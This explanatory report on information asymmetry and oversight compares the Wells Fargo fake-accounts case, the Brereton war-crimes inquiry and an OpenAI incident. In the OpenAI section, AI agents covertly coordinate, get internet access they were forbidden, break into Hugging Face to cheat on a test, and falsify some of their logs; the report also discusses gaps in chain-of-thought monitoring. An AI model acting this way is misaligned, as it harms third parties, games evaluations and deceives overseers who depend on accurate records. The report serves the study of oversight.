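# Information asymmetry and the detection of misbehaviour that supervisors cannot observe directly

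## What overseers can and cannot see

Information asymmetry exists when one party knows something that matters to another party who does not know it. It arises wherever people hand work to others. In 1973, the economist Stephen Ross called this an agency relationship, in which one party acts for another in some range of decisions, as an employee does for an employer. Economists call the two parties principal and agent. This report uses *overseer* and *delegate* instead, because "agent" now also means a kind of AI system. An overseer is a person or body that answers for work it does not itself watch. A delegate is the person or AI system that does the work, at the level of the organisation called the *frontline*. Between them there is often an *intermediate supervisor*, who sees more than the overseer and decides what to tell the overseer.

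An overseer who watched everything would gain little by delegating, so some misconduct will happen unobserved. How much of it is later discovered depends on the records the work leaves and what people do with them.

### Two chains of delegation

In the years before 2016, branch staff at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, opened accounts that customers had not authorised. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, traces what people knew at each level. The branch employee knew whether the customer had agreed. Managers above the branch could visit it, but day to day they followed a scorecard of sales against targets and a ranking against other districts. Carrie Tolstedt, the executive who ran the branch network, had sales totals, objections from some of her regional leaders, and the funding rate, which was the share of new accounts into which the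 customer had put more than a trivial sum. That rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

The board received presentations, but they did not give the total number of dismissals. In May 2015 management told the board's risk committee that the division had dismissed 230 employees, although the committee had asked for the total across the division. A year later a board committee received an accurate figure of 1,327 dismissals for sales violations, but it covered only 2014. Directors learned the total since 2011, about 5,300, only from the bank's legal settlements of September 2016.

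This version suits the directors who commissioned it, because in it others kept them uninformed. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called such inquiries only nominally independent and pointed out that a shareholder advisory firm had recommended votes against all four directors in charge of this one. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice. The dismissal figures are therefore more reliable than the inquiry's judgements about motive.

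The chain of oversight for AI is newer. An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Suppose an agent is repairing a program at the company that developed the agent. It reads files, runs commands and changes code. The employee who set the task sees the finished repair and the test results, and can open the record of the intermediate steps if she has time. Often she won't have time. The technology news site The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the AI developer Anthropic. The model's research team sees many such runs at once, mostly as success rates and alerts, and the company's leaders see whatever the team thinks worth raising, which is sometimes too little. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed agents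 on an improvised message board in late May, weeks before agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July were unaware of the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such missed signs.

A regulator is even further removed. The closest published example of what can be seen from outside is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished facts about how they used and monitored AI. But each company approved what METR could disclose of its private information, and could withdraw silently before doing so. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible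 nor very relevant. The Decoder reported that, to investigate an incident properly, METR would also want complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour. A regulator with legal powers might obtain all this, but one that relies on what a company volunteers is in roughly the same position as the Wells Fargo board.

### Hidden action

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, gave the name *hidden action* to conduct that the overseer cannot observe and has to infer from results, records or reports. The problem arises when the overseer does not see the act and the act influences the result without fully determining it. If every act led to its own distinct result, the overseer could work out the act from the result. In Arrow's formulation, the result is a random variable whose probability distribution depends on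 the act. More effort makes a good result likelier but does not guarantee it, and a good result can follow little effort. His example is the physician, whose patient cannot check whether the treatment was as careful as it could have been, since neither recovery nor death would show how careful it was.

At Wells Fargo, a fall in the funding rate, the share of accounts that received deposits, was a reason for suspicion because unauthorised accounts tend to stay empty. But customers also leave accounts empty for other reasons, so no single empty account proved misconduct. A passing test result from an AI agent is inconclusive in the same way, because the agent may have repaired the program or tampered with the test.

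Ignorance of what a delegate did is different from ignorance of what the delegate is like. Arrow calls the wider class to which the second belongs *hidden information*, and illustrates it with life insurance, where applicants may know better than the insurer how likely they are to die young. A bank that hires a dishonest cashier was ignorant of his character. If a cashier takes money from the till on a Tuesday, the bank is ignorant of an act, and it would be just as ignorant if he had been honest until then. The remedies differ accordingly. References, examinations and trial periods bear on character and skill, as do the tests that developers run on an AI model before release; only some trace of the work itself bears on the act. (Older writing calls the two problems moral hazard and adverse selection, terms from insurance that Arrow thought applicable only to special cases.)

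Hidden action can occur without bad intent. Overseers have used pay and penalties to discourage it for as long as they have used inspection. Models of these incentives are a separate subject.

### Four reasons for not knowing

"The board did not know" can describe quite different failures. In the simplest case, nobody recorded the act. If nobody writes down a conversation at a bank counter, head office cannot later recover what the customer said, however carefully it investigates.

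In other cases the record exists but nobody examines it as a whole. The Independent Directors of Wells Fargo found that the personnel department had a great deal of information about sales misconduct across its systems but had never developed a way to bring it together. Lawyers and personnel staff handled each complaint or lawsuit separately, so they missed the pattern.

A supervisor may also know about misbehaviour and not report it. The inquiry concluded that Tolstedt and her division's risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board. It thought they probably wanted to deal with the problem on their own terms, not to encourage it. The motive makes little difference to the overseer, because the board is equally uninformed whether the silence is well-meaning or corrupt.

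Lastly, someone may have falsified the record. An unauthorised account is a small falsification, because the bank's books show a decision that the customer never made. The logs of AI agents can be falsified too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) evaluated transcripts from the Hugging Face incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. A false record is worse than a missing one in one respect, because an overseer who might have questioned a gap tends to stop looking after finding a plausible entry.

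An overseer may also have the record and not understand it. This report treats this failure as a form of the unexamined record rather than as a fifth reason, since a figure that nobody interprets has not really been examined. United Nations University's *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?*, a June 2026 commentary by Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that a data scientist, a board member and a regulator can draw very different conclusions from the same dashboard. Marwala offers no data for this, but Wells Fargo is an example. The leaders of its branch network could see the funding rate and accepted low-quality accounts as a by-product of selling hard, without thinking enough about whether some of those accounts were unauthorised.

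### Audits, monitoring and reports

An overseer can learn of hidden action in three ways, each better at filling some gaps in information than others. An *audit* is a check of selected work or records after the fact. *Monitoring* is continuing observation of work or its records, by people or by software. A *report* here means information about misconduct volunteered by someone who saw it or did it.

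| Why the overseer does not know | Audit | Monitoring | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the act | Seldom; the auditor must find other traces, for instance by asking customers | Yes, from the day it begins | Yes, if a witness speaks |
| Nobody examined the record | Yes, for the work selected | Yes, for whatever people or software actually read | Partly, by showing where to look |
| Someone knew and did not pass it on | Only if the findings bypass that person | Only if the alerts bypass that person | Yes, if the witness can bypass that person |
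| Someone falsified the record | If the auditor compares it with an independent source | If the delegate cannot alter what the monitor receives | Yes, if someone who knows speaks |

Information about misconduct can arrive by all three routes and still not reach the people responsible for the organisation, as happened at Wells Fargo. The bank's auditors reviewed the controls on sales and largely found them effective, but did not see it as their job to ask why staff were misbehaving. The funding rate was a form of monitoring. Allegations of sales misconduct rose fairly steadily from 2007 and peaked in the last quarter of 2013, when a newspaper published an article on sales practices in Los Angeles. Management first identified the matter to the board as a noteworthy risk in February 2014, after the press coverage.

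Three quantities describe how well an audit or a monitor detects misconduct. *Coverage* is the share of work it examines. The *detection rate* is the share of examined misconduct it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of examined proper conduct it flags.

Take an invented bank that opens 10,000 accounts in a month, 100 of them without the customer's consent. An auditor picks 2,000 at random and telephones the customers. Coverage is 20%, and the sample should contain about 20 unauthorised accounts and 1,980 proper ones. If the auditor flags 15 of the 20, the detection rate is 75%. If she also flags 99 of the proper accounts, perhaps because customers have forgotten agreeing to them, the false-alarm rate is 5%. She has found 15 of the bank's 100 unauthorised accounts, which is coverage multiplied by the detection rate:

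0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15

The overseer missed 85 accounts with misconduct, 80 of which were never in her sample. Better detection within the sample would have found at most five more. A detection rate therefore gives little idea of how much misconduct an overseer will find unless the coverage is also reported. How far to trust a flag also depends on how common misconduct is.

### What an AI agent leaves behind

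A *log* is the stored record of what an AI agent read, wrote and did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the British and American government AI institutes, METR and elsewhere, lists what logs usually contain. They record the instructions and messages the model received and the outputs it produced, including each call to a tool. They also record what came back, such as the text of a web page, a terminal's response or an error message, along with times, costs and error codes. Some logs also include the *chain of thought*, the text in which the model reasons before it acts or answers.

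The chain of thought has no close counterpart in human work. A bank clerk does not write out his reasons before opening each account. If an agent's log includes a plan to cheat, the plan is evidence of intent that the actions alone might not provide. But the chain of thought may omit or misstate what led to the action. Outsiders may also lack access to it; METR needed the companies' agreement to read it in raw form.

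Unlike human work, an agent's work can be recorded at almost every step, because the agent acts by sending text and commands through other software. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, describes two ways of making a log. Developers can build recording code into the agent's own software, or they can intercept traffic where it meets a tool or another system. Either way, the log contains only what someone set it up to capture. It may show that a call took place, when, and at what cost, without showing what passed between agent and tool. If it omits permissions, it can show that an agent deleted a file but not whether the agent was allowed to. Wang and colleagues conclude that even a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence.

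The second difference is volume. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues assembled 1,247 transcripts of AI models attempting security puzzles. At twenty minutes each, one person would need about 416 hours, or some ten working weeks, to read them. Even that is a small research collection. Wijk and colleagues examined evaluations that had launched tens of thousands of agents. Dubois and colleagues call reading everything impractical for large collections, and advise people to read a sample and use automated scanners for the rest. In their own first attempt at scanning, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find cases where the model had refused to go on. The search found a few cases but missed others because models refused in different words. They concluded that they needed a more sophisticated method, and one option is to have AI models read the transcripts.

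Delegating work to AI agents therefore narrows the first of the four gaps and widens the second. A clerk's overseer often has no record of the work, while an agent's overseer is more likely to have a record that no person has read, and depends on software to pick out the parts worth reading.

### The kinds of evidence

How well oversight works is an empirical question. Inquiries reconstruct a single failure in enough detail to show how far knowledge of the problem reached, but because governments and boards commission them after disasters, they show little about how often the same arrangements succeed. Economic models show what a self-interested delegate would do under a given rule for pay and inspection. Probability theory gives the share of alarms that will be false when misconduct is rare.

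Researchers use field experiments to test whether audits or monitoring change what people do. They introduce a check in some places, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Fraud records and staff surveys cover many more organisations and can show how known cases were discovered, but they omit misconduct that nobody noticed. With AI models, researchers can plant the misbehaviour themselves and count how much of it a monitor misses, which they can rarely do with people. Observing AI agents at work provides examples of misbehaviour that nobody staged, but only those that monitoring caught and someone chose to publish.

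## Three inquiries into misconduct that senior people did not see

Australian special forces soldiers in Afghanistan, branch staff at Wells Fargo and AI agents at OpenAI all engaged in serious misconduct that the people responsible for them were slow to discover. In each case, investigators later pieced together who had known what. The inquiries varied a good deal in their independence. A judge led the Australian inquiry, Wells Fargo's directors commissioned the inquiry into their own bank, and OpenAI largely investigated itself, with some outside help.

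### The Brereton inquiry

The Australian inquiry began because the chief of the Defence Force wanted to know whether there was any truth in rumours of unlawful conduct by special forces in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2016. The force's Inspector-General gave the task to Paul Brereton, a serving judge and a major-general in the Army Reserve. *Australia/Afghanistan, Inquiry into the Conduct of Australian Defence Forces*, Hare's teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints long extracts from Brereton's report of November 2020.

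Brereton found credible information that members of the special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two others. Most of the dead were prisoners. He thought 25 current or former service members had taken part, as principals or accessories. None of the killings he counted was a doubtful decision made in the heat of battle, and no witness claimed to have misunderstood the rules.

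"Credible information" is a lower standard than proof. The inquiry was not a criminal trial and made no findings of guilt. It examined 28 other incidents in detail and found nothing to substantiate the rumours about them, and it stopped work on 11 more.

Brereton placed responsibility overwhelmingly with a small number of patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants. They led the men who entered a compound and controlled what the officers above them heard about it. So in these cases everyone higher up depended for information on the soldiers' immediate supervisor, who had the most to hide. According to the inquiry, some patrol commanders ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner to get their first kill. The junior soldiers knew what had happened, but they had worked hard to get into the regiment, and a patrol commander could end their careers. Those who had shot a prisoner also had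 their own reasons to keep quiet.

The inquiry found no evidence that anyone above the patrols, from troop commanders up to defence headquarters in Australia, knew of war crimes or was recklessly indifferent to them. Brereton also concluded that these commanders had not neglected any reasonable step that would have prevented or detected the killings. One reason was that few people would have imagined elite soldiers doing such things, so few would have been looking for them. The other was *mission command*, the Australian Army's practice of setting an aim and leaving subordinates to decide how to reach it. Close supervision would have contradicted this practice, particularly in the special forces, where patrol commanders had great independence.

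The layout of operations also limited what officers knew. For sound tactical reasons, troop commanders usually watched from a position some way from the compound, where they could not see what happened inside. Patrols kept information to themselves. In the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), troop commanders were on their first deployment with the task group, among sergeants and corporals who had acted as gatekeepers when the commanders applied to join. Officers who tried to regain some control were ostracised, and their superiors often did not back them.

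Brereton qualifies the finding that officers knew nothing. By late 2012 or 2013, some troop commanders, and possibly some squadron commanders above them, suspected or knew that soldiers carried weapons to place beside the dead. They thought the purpose was to avoid awkward questions when soldiers had lawfully killed a man who turned out to be unarmed. The inquiry called the practice dishonest but did not treat awareness of it as awareness of murder. That seems fair, but an officer who knew of the practice also knew that photographs of the dead were poor evidence of how they had died.

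### Why the earlier checks found nothing

The Defence Force had several checks. Accounts of each operation went up the chain of command, with photographs of the dead and what lay near them. If someone complained, an officer carried out a "quick assessment", and a fuller inquiry or a military police investigation could follow.

Nearly all of this depended on what the patrol supplied. A weapon placed beside the body made a dead prisoner look like a combatant, and the patrol agreed on a story to match. Even staff who did not know about the killings helped make the false accounts convincing. They routinely embellished accounts of lawful operations too, using stock phrases, so that higher headquarters would not ask questions. Legal officers explained what an account needed to state to show compliance with the rules of engagement. Patrol commanders learned from all this how to describe an incident.

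Once lawful and unlawful killings produced much the same paperwork, headquarters could not have told them apart by reading more reports.

Complaints from Afghans were the main source of information that did not pass through the patrol. Assessing officers tended to presume that these were insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation, which the inquiry thought unfounded. They generally saw their job as collecting evidence to refute the complaint, and they trusted the soldiers' word. Inquiry officers sometimes followed, but they were not suspicious enough and lacked some of the skills needed for what was in effect a murder investigation. These checks had little chance of finding misconduct, and they did some harm because senior commanders placed too much confidence in the results and counted them as evidence of innocence.

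Brereton got further mainly because he could protect witnesses. Prosecutors may not use what a witness told the inquiry, or anything they discover as a result, against that witness, unless the charge is giving false evidence. They may use it against other people. A soldier could therefore describe a killing in which he had taken part and name the man who ordered it. The inquiry thought soldiers would have been unlikely to talk without this protection. The protection also means that some participants will never face prosecution. Brereton dealt with this by giving priority to those who had ordered killings over those who had carried them out.

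Video also provided evidence that did not depend on the patrols' own accounts. Some soldiers wore their own helmet cameras, and the footage exposed at least one apparent war crime. TRT World's *Australian soldier charged of killing an unarmed Afghan freed on bail* describes the case of Dad Mohammad, whom a soldier allegedly shot in a wheat field in 2012. His father complained to the Defence Force. In 2020, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation showed helmet-camera footage of the shooting, and the defence minister then referred the allegation to the police. Brereton thought that official helmet cameras might do more than any other single measure to give assurance that soldiers used force lawfully.

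He did not claim to have found everything, and he thought witnesses had probably deceived him in some cases. He found a consistent pattern of misconduct in at least two SAS squadrons but none in the 2nd Commando Regiment, and he could not rule out that his team had been less successful at getting commandos to talk. On balance, he attributed the difference to the commandos' officers, who had remained in practical command. Either explanation would produce a low number of known incidents, so that number cannot show which is right. All but two of the people who worked on the inquiry were serving members of the Defence Force, which doesn't make its favourable view of senior officers wrong but is a reason to examine that view closely.

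### Should the commanders have known?

Samuel White, a researcher in international law who trained as an infantry officer, objects to that view in the Lieber Institute's *Mission Command Responsibility* (2025). He accepts mission command itself but says Brereton used it to excuse ignorance. White argues that a commander may leave decisions to subordinates but must still ensure that systems exist to detect and prevent wrongdoing, and has failed if those systems fail. He expects commanders to know their people, check what they hear and respond to signs of trouble, but not to watch every act.

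Part of the disagreement turns on the legal test. White relies on the trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita after the Second World War, which established that commanders answer for crimes they knew about *or should have known about*. He finds the same idea in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The Australian law that implements the treaty, which Hare reprints from Brereton's report, is narrower. It makes a military commander criminally responsible if two things are true:

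- the commander knew that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, or was reckless as to whether they were; and
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

In Australian criminal law, recklessness generally requires awareness of a substantial risk. A commander who suspected nothing would therefore escape conviction however poor the unit's systems were, whereas under the test White prefers, those systems could be the reason for convicting.

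The choice between the tests affects whether commanders have reason to look for misconduct. If the law punishes only knowledge and recklessness, an officer is safer not asking. A duty to maintain a working system for detecting misconduct removes that advantage, though it could also make officers liable when a determined patrol evaded a sensible system.

Brereton's own findings give White a good deal of support. The inquiry criticised commanders for accepting lapses in professional standards, for sanitising accounts and for not questioning what soldiers on the ground told them. It held them morally accountable for what happened under their command, whether or not they knew about it. These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that commanders missed no reasonable step that would have detected the crimes.

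Brereton is more convincing on what a single officer could have achieved. A troop commander who doubted a patrol's account would have faced planted evidence, an agreed story and colleagues who thought it disloyal to ask. Official cameras and better-trained investigators might well have worked, but a junior officer on a first deployment could hardly have introduced them. White's objection therefore seems stronger against senior commanders than against the young officers closest to the killings.

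### Allegations, charges and proof

Brereton recommended that the Defence Force refer 36 matters, concerning 19 people, to the federal police. Few have led to charges so far. The government set up an Office of the Special Investigator to work with the police, and in April 2026 its director of investigations said that investigators had looked into 53 alleged war crimes and closed 39 of the investigations without charges (WSOC-TV, *Former Australian soldier charged with committing 5 war crime murders in Afghanistan*).

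By then prosecutors had charged two men. Oliver Schulz, accused of shooting Dad Mohammad, has pleaded not guilty. Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated living veteran, faces charges over the deaths of five Afghans in 2009 and 2012. Police first announced five counts of war crime murder, but AP's *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026) reports that the charges laid in court were two counts of war crime murder and three of aiding or abetting one. He denies the charges and told a radio interviewer, "I didn't bloody murder anyone", in extracts quoted in The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026).

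Similar allegations against Roberts-Smith came before a civil court when he sued several newspapers for defamation. KIOS's *Australia charges ex‑soldier with 5 war‑crime murders in Afghanistan* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against him in 2023, finding that he had probably killed four noncombatants unlawfully. Soldiers who had served beside him testified. The judge decided on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

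An inquiry can therefore find an allegation credible, and a civil judge can find it probably true, even though it remains unproven in a criminal trial. Some of the 39 closed investigations may have lacked evidence that a court could use, so they should not be counted as 39 false allegations. It would also be wrong to describe the 39 deaths in Brereton's report as 39 proven murders.

### Wells Fargo

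Head office at Wells Fargo received far more information about misconduct than Australian headquarters did. The bank had dismissed thousands of people for misconduct. In their April 2017 report, the independent directors had to explain why so many dismissals had not led senior people to conclude that something was wrong with the way the bank sold accounts.

Branch staff opened the accounts under pressure to meet sales targets. Their managers were ranked on the same sales, so investigating suspicious ones could hurt a manager's own ranking. That may be why concerns came more often from other sources, such as complaints, lawsuits and the few regional leaders who objected to the targets.

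Personnel staff and lawyers handled the cases separately, so each one could look settled once the bank had enforced the rule that the employee broke. Only someone who looked at the total could see that thousands of employees were breaking the same rule. The Australian quick assessments had a similar weakness, since an officer who sets out to refute one complaint is unlikely to ask how many others are like it.

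The number of dismissals can also reassure people when it should worry them. When management told the risk committee in 2015 that 230 employees had been dismissed, a director could have taken this as a sign that the controls worked. Whether 230 is a lot depends on how many other employees were doing the same thing without getting caught, which the number of dismissals cannot show.

The figure was also incomplete, at less than a fifth of the number of dismissals for sales violations in 2014 alone. The committee had asked for the right statistic, but its only source was the managers whose performance that statistic reflected. An independent count by the bank's auditors could have exposed the gap in 2015, over a year before the legal settlements did.

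As with the helmet-camera footage in Australia, journalists got some of the story out before the organisation's own channels brought it to the top.

The inquiry could not determine why Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, kept the number of dismissals from the board. It did not interview her, so its view of her motives rests on other people's evidence.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

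Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately, and mostly without internet access, found ways to message each other and get online. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of them took part in breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to cheat on a test they were taking, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

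People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July security incident were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
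| 5 July | After a service used by the agents failed, responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and connected its agents to the break-in |

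No one at OpenAI appears to have hidden anything from the leaders. The responders identified the message board and the test behind it on 27 June, but as far as one can tell from outside, they lacked a reason to think that agents messaging each other was serious in itself. A week later, staff treated the failure of the service mainly as a security fault. They removed exposed credentials, blocked the known weakness and told the supplier. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but agents had set up another by 8 July, the day after the tests resumed.

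OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter post of the same day, it says that they should have done so. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, claims more than either statement and more than the evidence supports. Staff did respond on 5 July, and the break-in still happened. An earlier response would have prevented it only if people had understood what the agents were doing and kept the tests switched off.

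The alert of 19 July was partly luck, because it came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so investigators might have made the connection without the alert, though perhaps later. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its part on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*.

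### Would better monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI says they did not run on these tests, so it made no difference how good the monitors were. The tests also ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, because the company wanted to measure what the models could do without restraint. It therefore had more reason to watch these agents than those doing everyday coding.

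OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because several agents wrote openly in their chains of thought that what they were doing was probably unauthorised.

There are reasons to discount the claim, though. After the incident, OpenAI used the investigation's findings to improve its monitors' ability to spot these behaviours, so it was testing them on behaviour they had already been improved to catch. The claim also comes without a false-alarm rate, and a monitor that paged staff about everything would have paged them in time too. Nor does paging staff by itself stop a run. An alert reached them on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and they let the run continue.

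The company's new escalation rules deal with that last problem more directly. In June, the people on call needed a reason to stop the test, whereas responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the attack, during all reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for success at tasks) and all evaluations in which they use tools.

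Much of the rest was still a plan in August. OpenAI was defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It was also working on software to end a test if nobody answers the page. How well the 30-minute rule works will depend heavily on how often the alerts are wrong. People who repeatedly have to halt expensive work for nothing may become quick to declare an alert false.

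### What the outside investigators could examine

The main outside check on OpenAI's account comes from Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after problems emerged with the data. They took no payment, interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw chains of thought.

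The investigators' access was generous by industry standards, but limited. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models and what they did. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions.

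This investigation offers strong evidence about the agents but almost none about the people. OpenAI's own account is the only source for what the team saw in late May, why on-call staff let the run continue in June and what the leaders understood on 5 July. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company's report for containing essentially nothing about how its employees reasoned. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. Brereton could question soldiers under legal protection about what they had known, but no outsider has yet done anything comparable at OpenAI.

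The evidence about the agents has weaknesses too. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the main message board, so they don't cover what the other agents in the same tests were doing. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity for the main week. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and people could not have read so much in the time available. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. They caught these agents in a number of errors and admit that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

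### What the cases share, and what they leave out

In all three organisations, somebody near the frontline knew important facts early. The people who failed to pass them on, or to ask for them, often had respectable motives. Brereton makes this point about the Defence Force, where loyalty and trust in subordinates contributed to a habit of avoiding scrutiny. Tolstedt may have believed that she was dealing with the problem. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have made an ordinary judgement about whether a test could continue. An overseer who worries only about dishonest subordinates would have missed much of this.

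Formal checks did worst when they relied on information from the people under suspicion. Australian headquarters relied on the patrols' own accounts, and the Wells Fargo committee relied on a figure from management. OpenAI did better once its responders could compare their findings with those of Hugging Face, which had its own records of the same events.

These cases can't support much general advice about oversight, because people hold inquiries only into misconduct that has come to light. Suppose that 100 organisations let frontline teams write the only record of their own work, and that five of them have a scandal. All five inquiries will find this arrangement and probably condemn it, although the other 95 organisations have it too. To learn whether it contributed, one would need to know how often scandals occur in organisations that keep independent records. Even this comparison could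 mislead, because independent records make misconduct easier to discover, so the better-run organisations might have more known scandals despite less actual misconduct.

The inquiries omit two kinds of case, and the omissions bias the evidence in opposite directions. Some misconduct is never discovered, so the known cases understate how often oversight fails. Misconduct that a supervisor catches on the first day does not lead to a judicial inquiry, so many occasions when ordinary checks work are also left out, which makes detection look slower than it usually is.

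Hindsight also makes the alert of 27 June look damning. To judge the staff who let the test continue, one would want to know how many similar alerts they had seen that spring and how many of those had come to nothing.

METR has since proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such a log would record minor incidents and false starts as well as the notorious ones, but only those that somebody had noticed.

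## Economic models of hidden action and inspection

Economists begin with incentives, rather than working backwards from a scandal to its causes as inquiries do. They imagine a self-interested delegate and an overseer who has to pay for every check, and they work out what each would do. The sometimes unexpected results can show which remedies should make a difference if people respond to incentives roughly as economists suppose, but not how much misconduct a real bank or army has.

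### Expected punishment

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking a rule as a choice much like any other. A person does it if he expects to end up better off than he would by spending his time on something else. The authorities can influence the choice through the probability of conviction, p, and the punishment that follows, f. Someone who gains Y from an offence keeps Y if he gets away with it and is left with Y − f if he does not. If he cares only about the average result, and honesty would bring him nothing extra, he offends when

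Y > p × f

The *expected punishment* is the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. A one-in-ten chance of losing 100 and an even chance of losing 20 both come to 10, so they should equally deter someone who is indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk will be more afraid of the small chance of a large loss. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally believed the likelihood of conviction matters more than the severity of the sentence, and that early estimates for seven American felonies mostly agreed with them. In his theory, this implies that offenders enjoy risk. A simpler explanation may be that people don't think much about a punishment they never expect to receive.

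Catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very heavily. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

Employers can't do much to make up for a low chance of detection with harsher penalties, because the worst they can usually do is dismiss someone. If losing her job would cost a bank clerk the equivalent of 20,000 and cheating is worth 1,000 to her, the bank needs at least a 5% chance of catching her to deter her, and it can't lower that figure by changing its disciplinary code.

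Becker added up the harm offences do, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. He then looked for the combination of the probability of conviction (p) and the severity of punishment (f) that made the total smallest. Some misconduct usually remains at that point, because preventing it would cost more than it saves.

### Which evidence is worth using

Becker assumed that spending more money could raise the probability of conviction, but he did not ask what evidence an overseer should look at. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) addressed that question. In his model, the overseer sees a result x, which depends partly on the delegate's effort a and partly on luck. She may also see a second signal y, such as a supervisor's note, and must decide whether the delegate's pay should depend on y.

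Holmström proved that it should whenever y carries information about effort that x does not already contain. The signal can be very noisy, provided that collecting and using it costs nothing. It is worthless only if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

Effort appears only in the factor h, which does not involve the signal y. Once the overseer knows the result, the signal is equally likely whatever the delegate did, so she can learn nothing more about effort from it.

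Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. A flat wage would give him no reason to try. Paying him according to the running time gives him a reason, but it also exposes him to a lot of bad luck, and he will want compensation for that. In Holmström's numerical version, the best contract produces half the effort the owner could get if she could watch him. If the machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't look after, an owner who can tell which part broke can pay him more when the failure was not his fault. She can then give him the same incentive with less risk.

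The funding rate at Wells Fargo was a signal of this kind because it contained information that the sales totals lacked. Holmström's criterion therefore implies that assessments of branch managers should include it.

Holmström's result does not show how valuable a signal is, so one that costs money to collect may not be worth having. He also assumed that both parties know how the probabilities depend on effort, which an overseer who is new to the work may not know. In his model, the overseer can work out exactly what a rational delegate will do under a given pay scheme, so she uses the evidence to make the scheme effective rather than to find out what he did.

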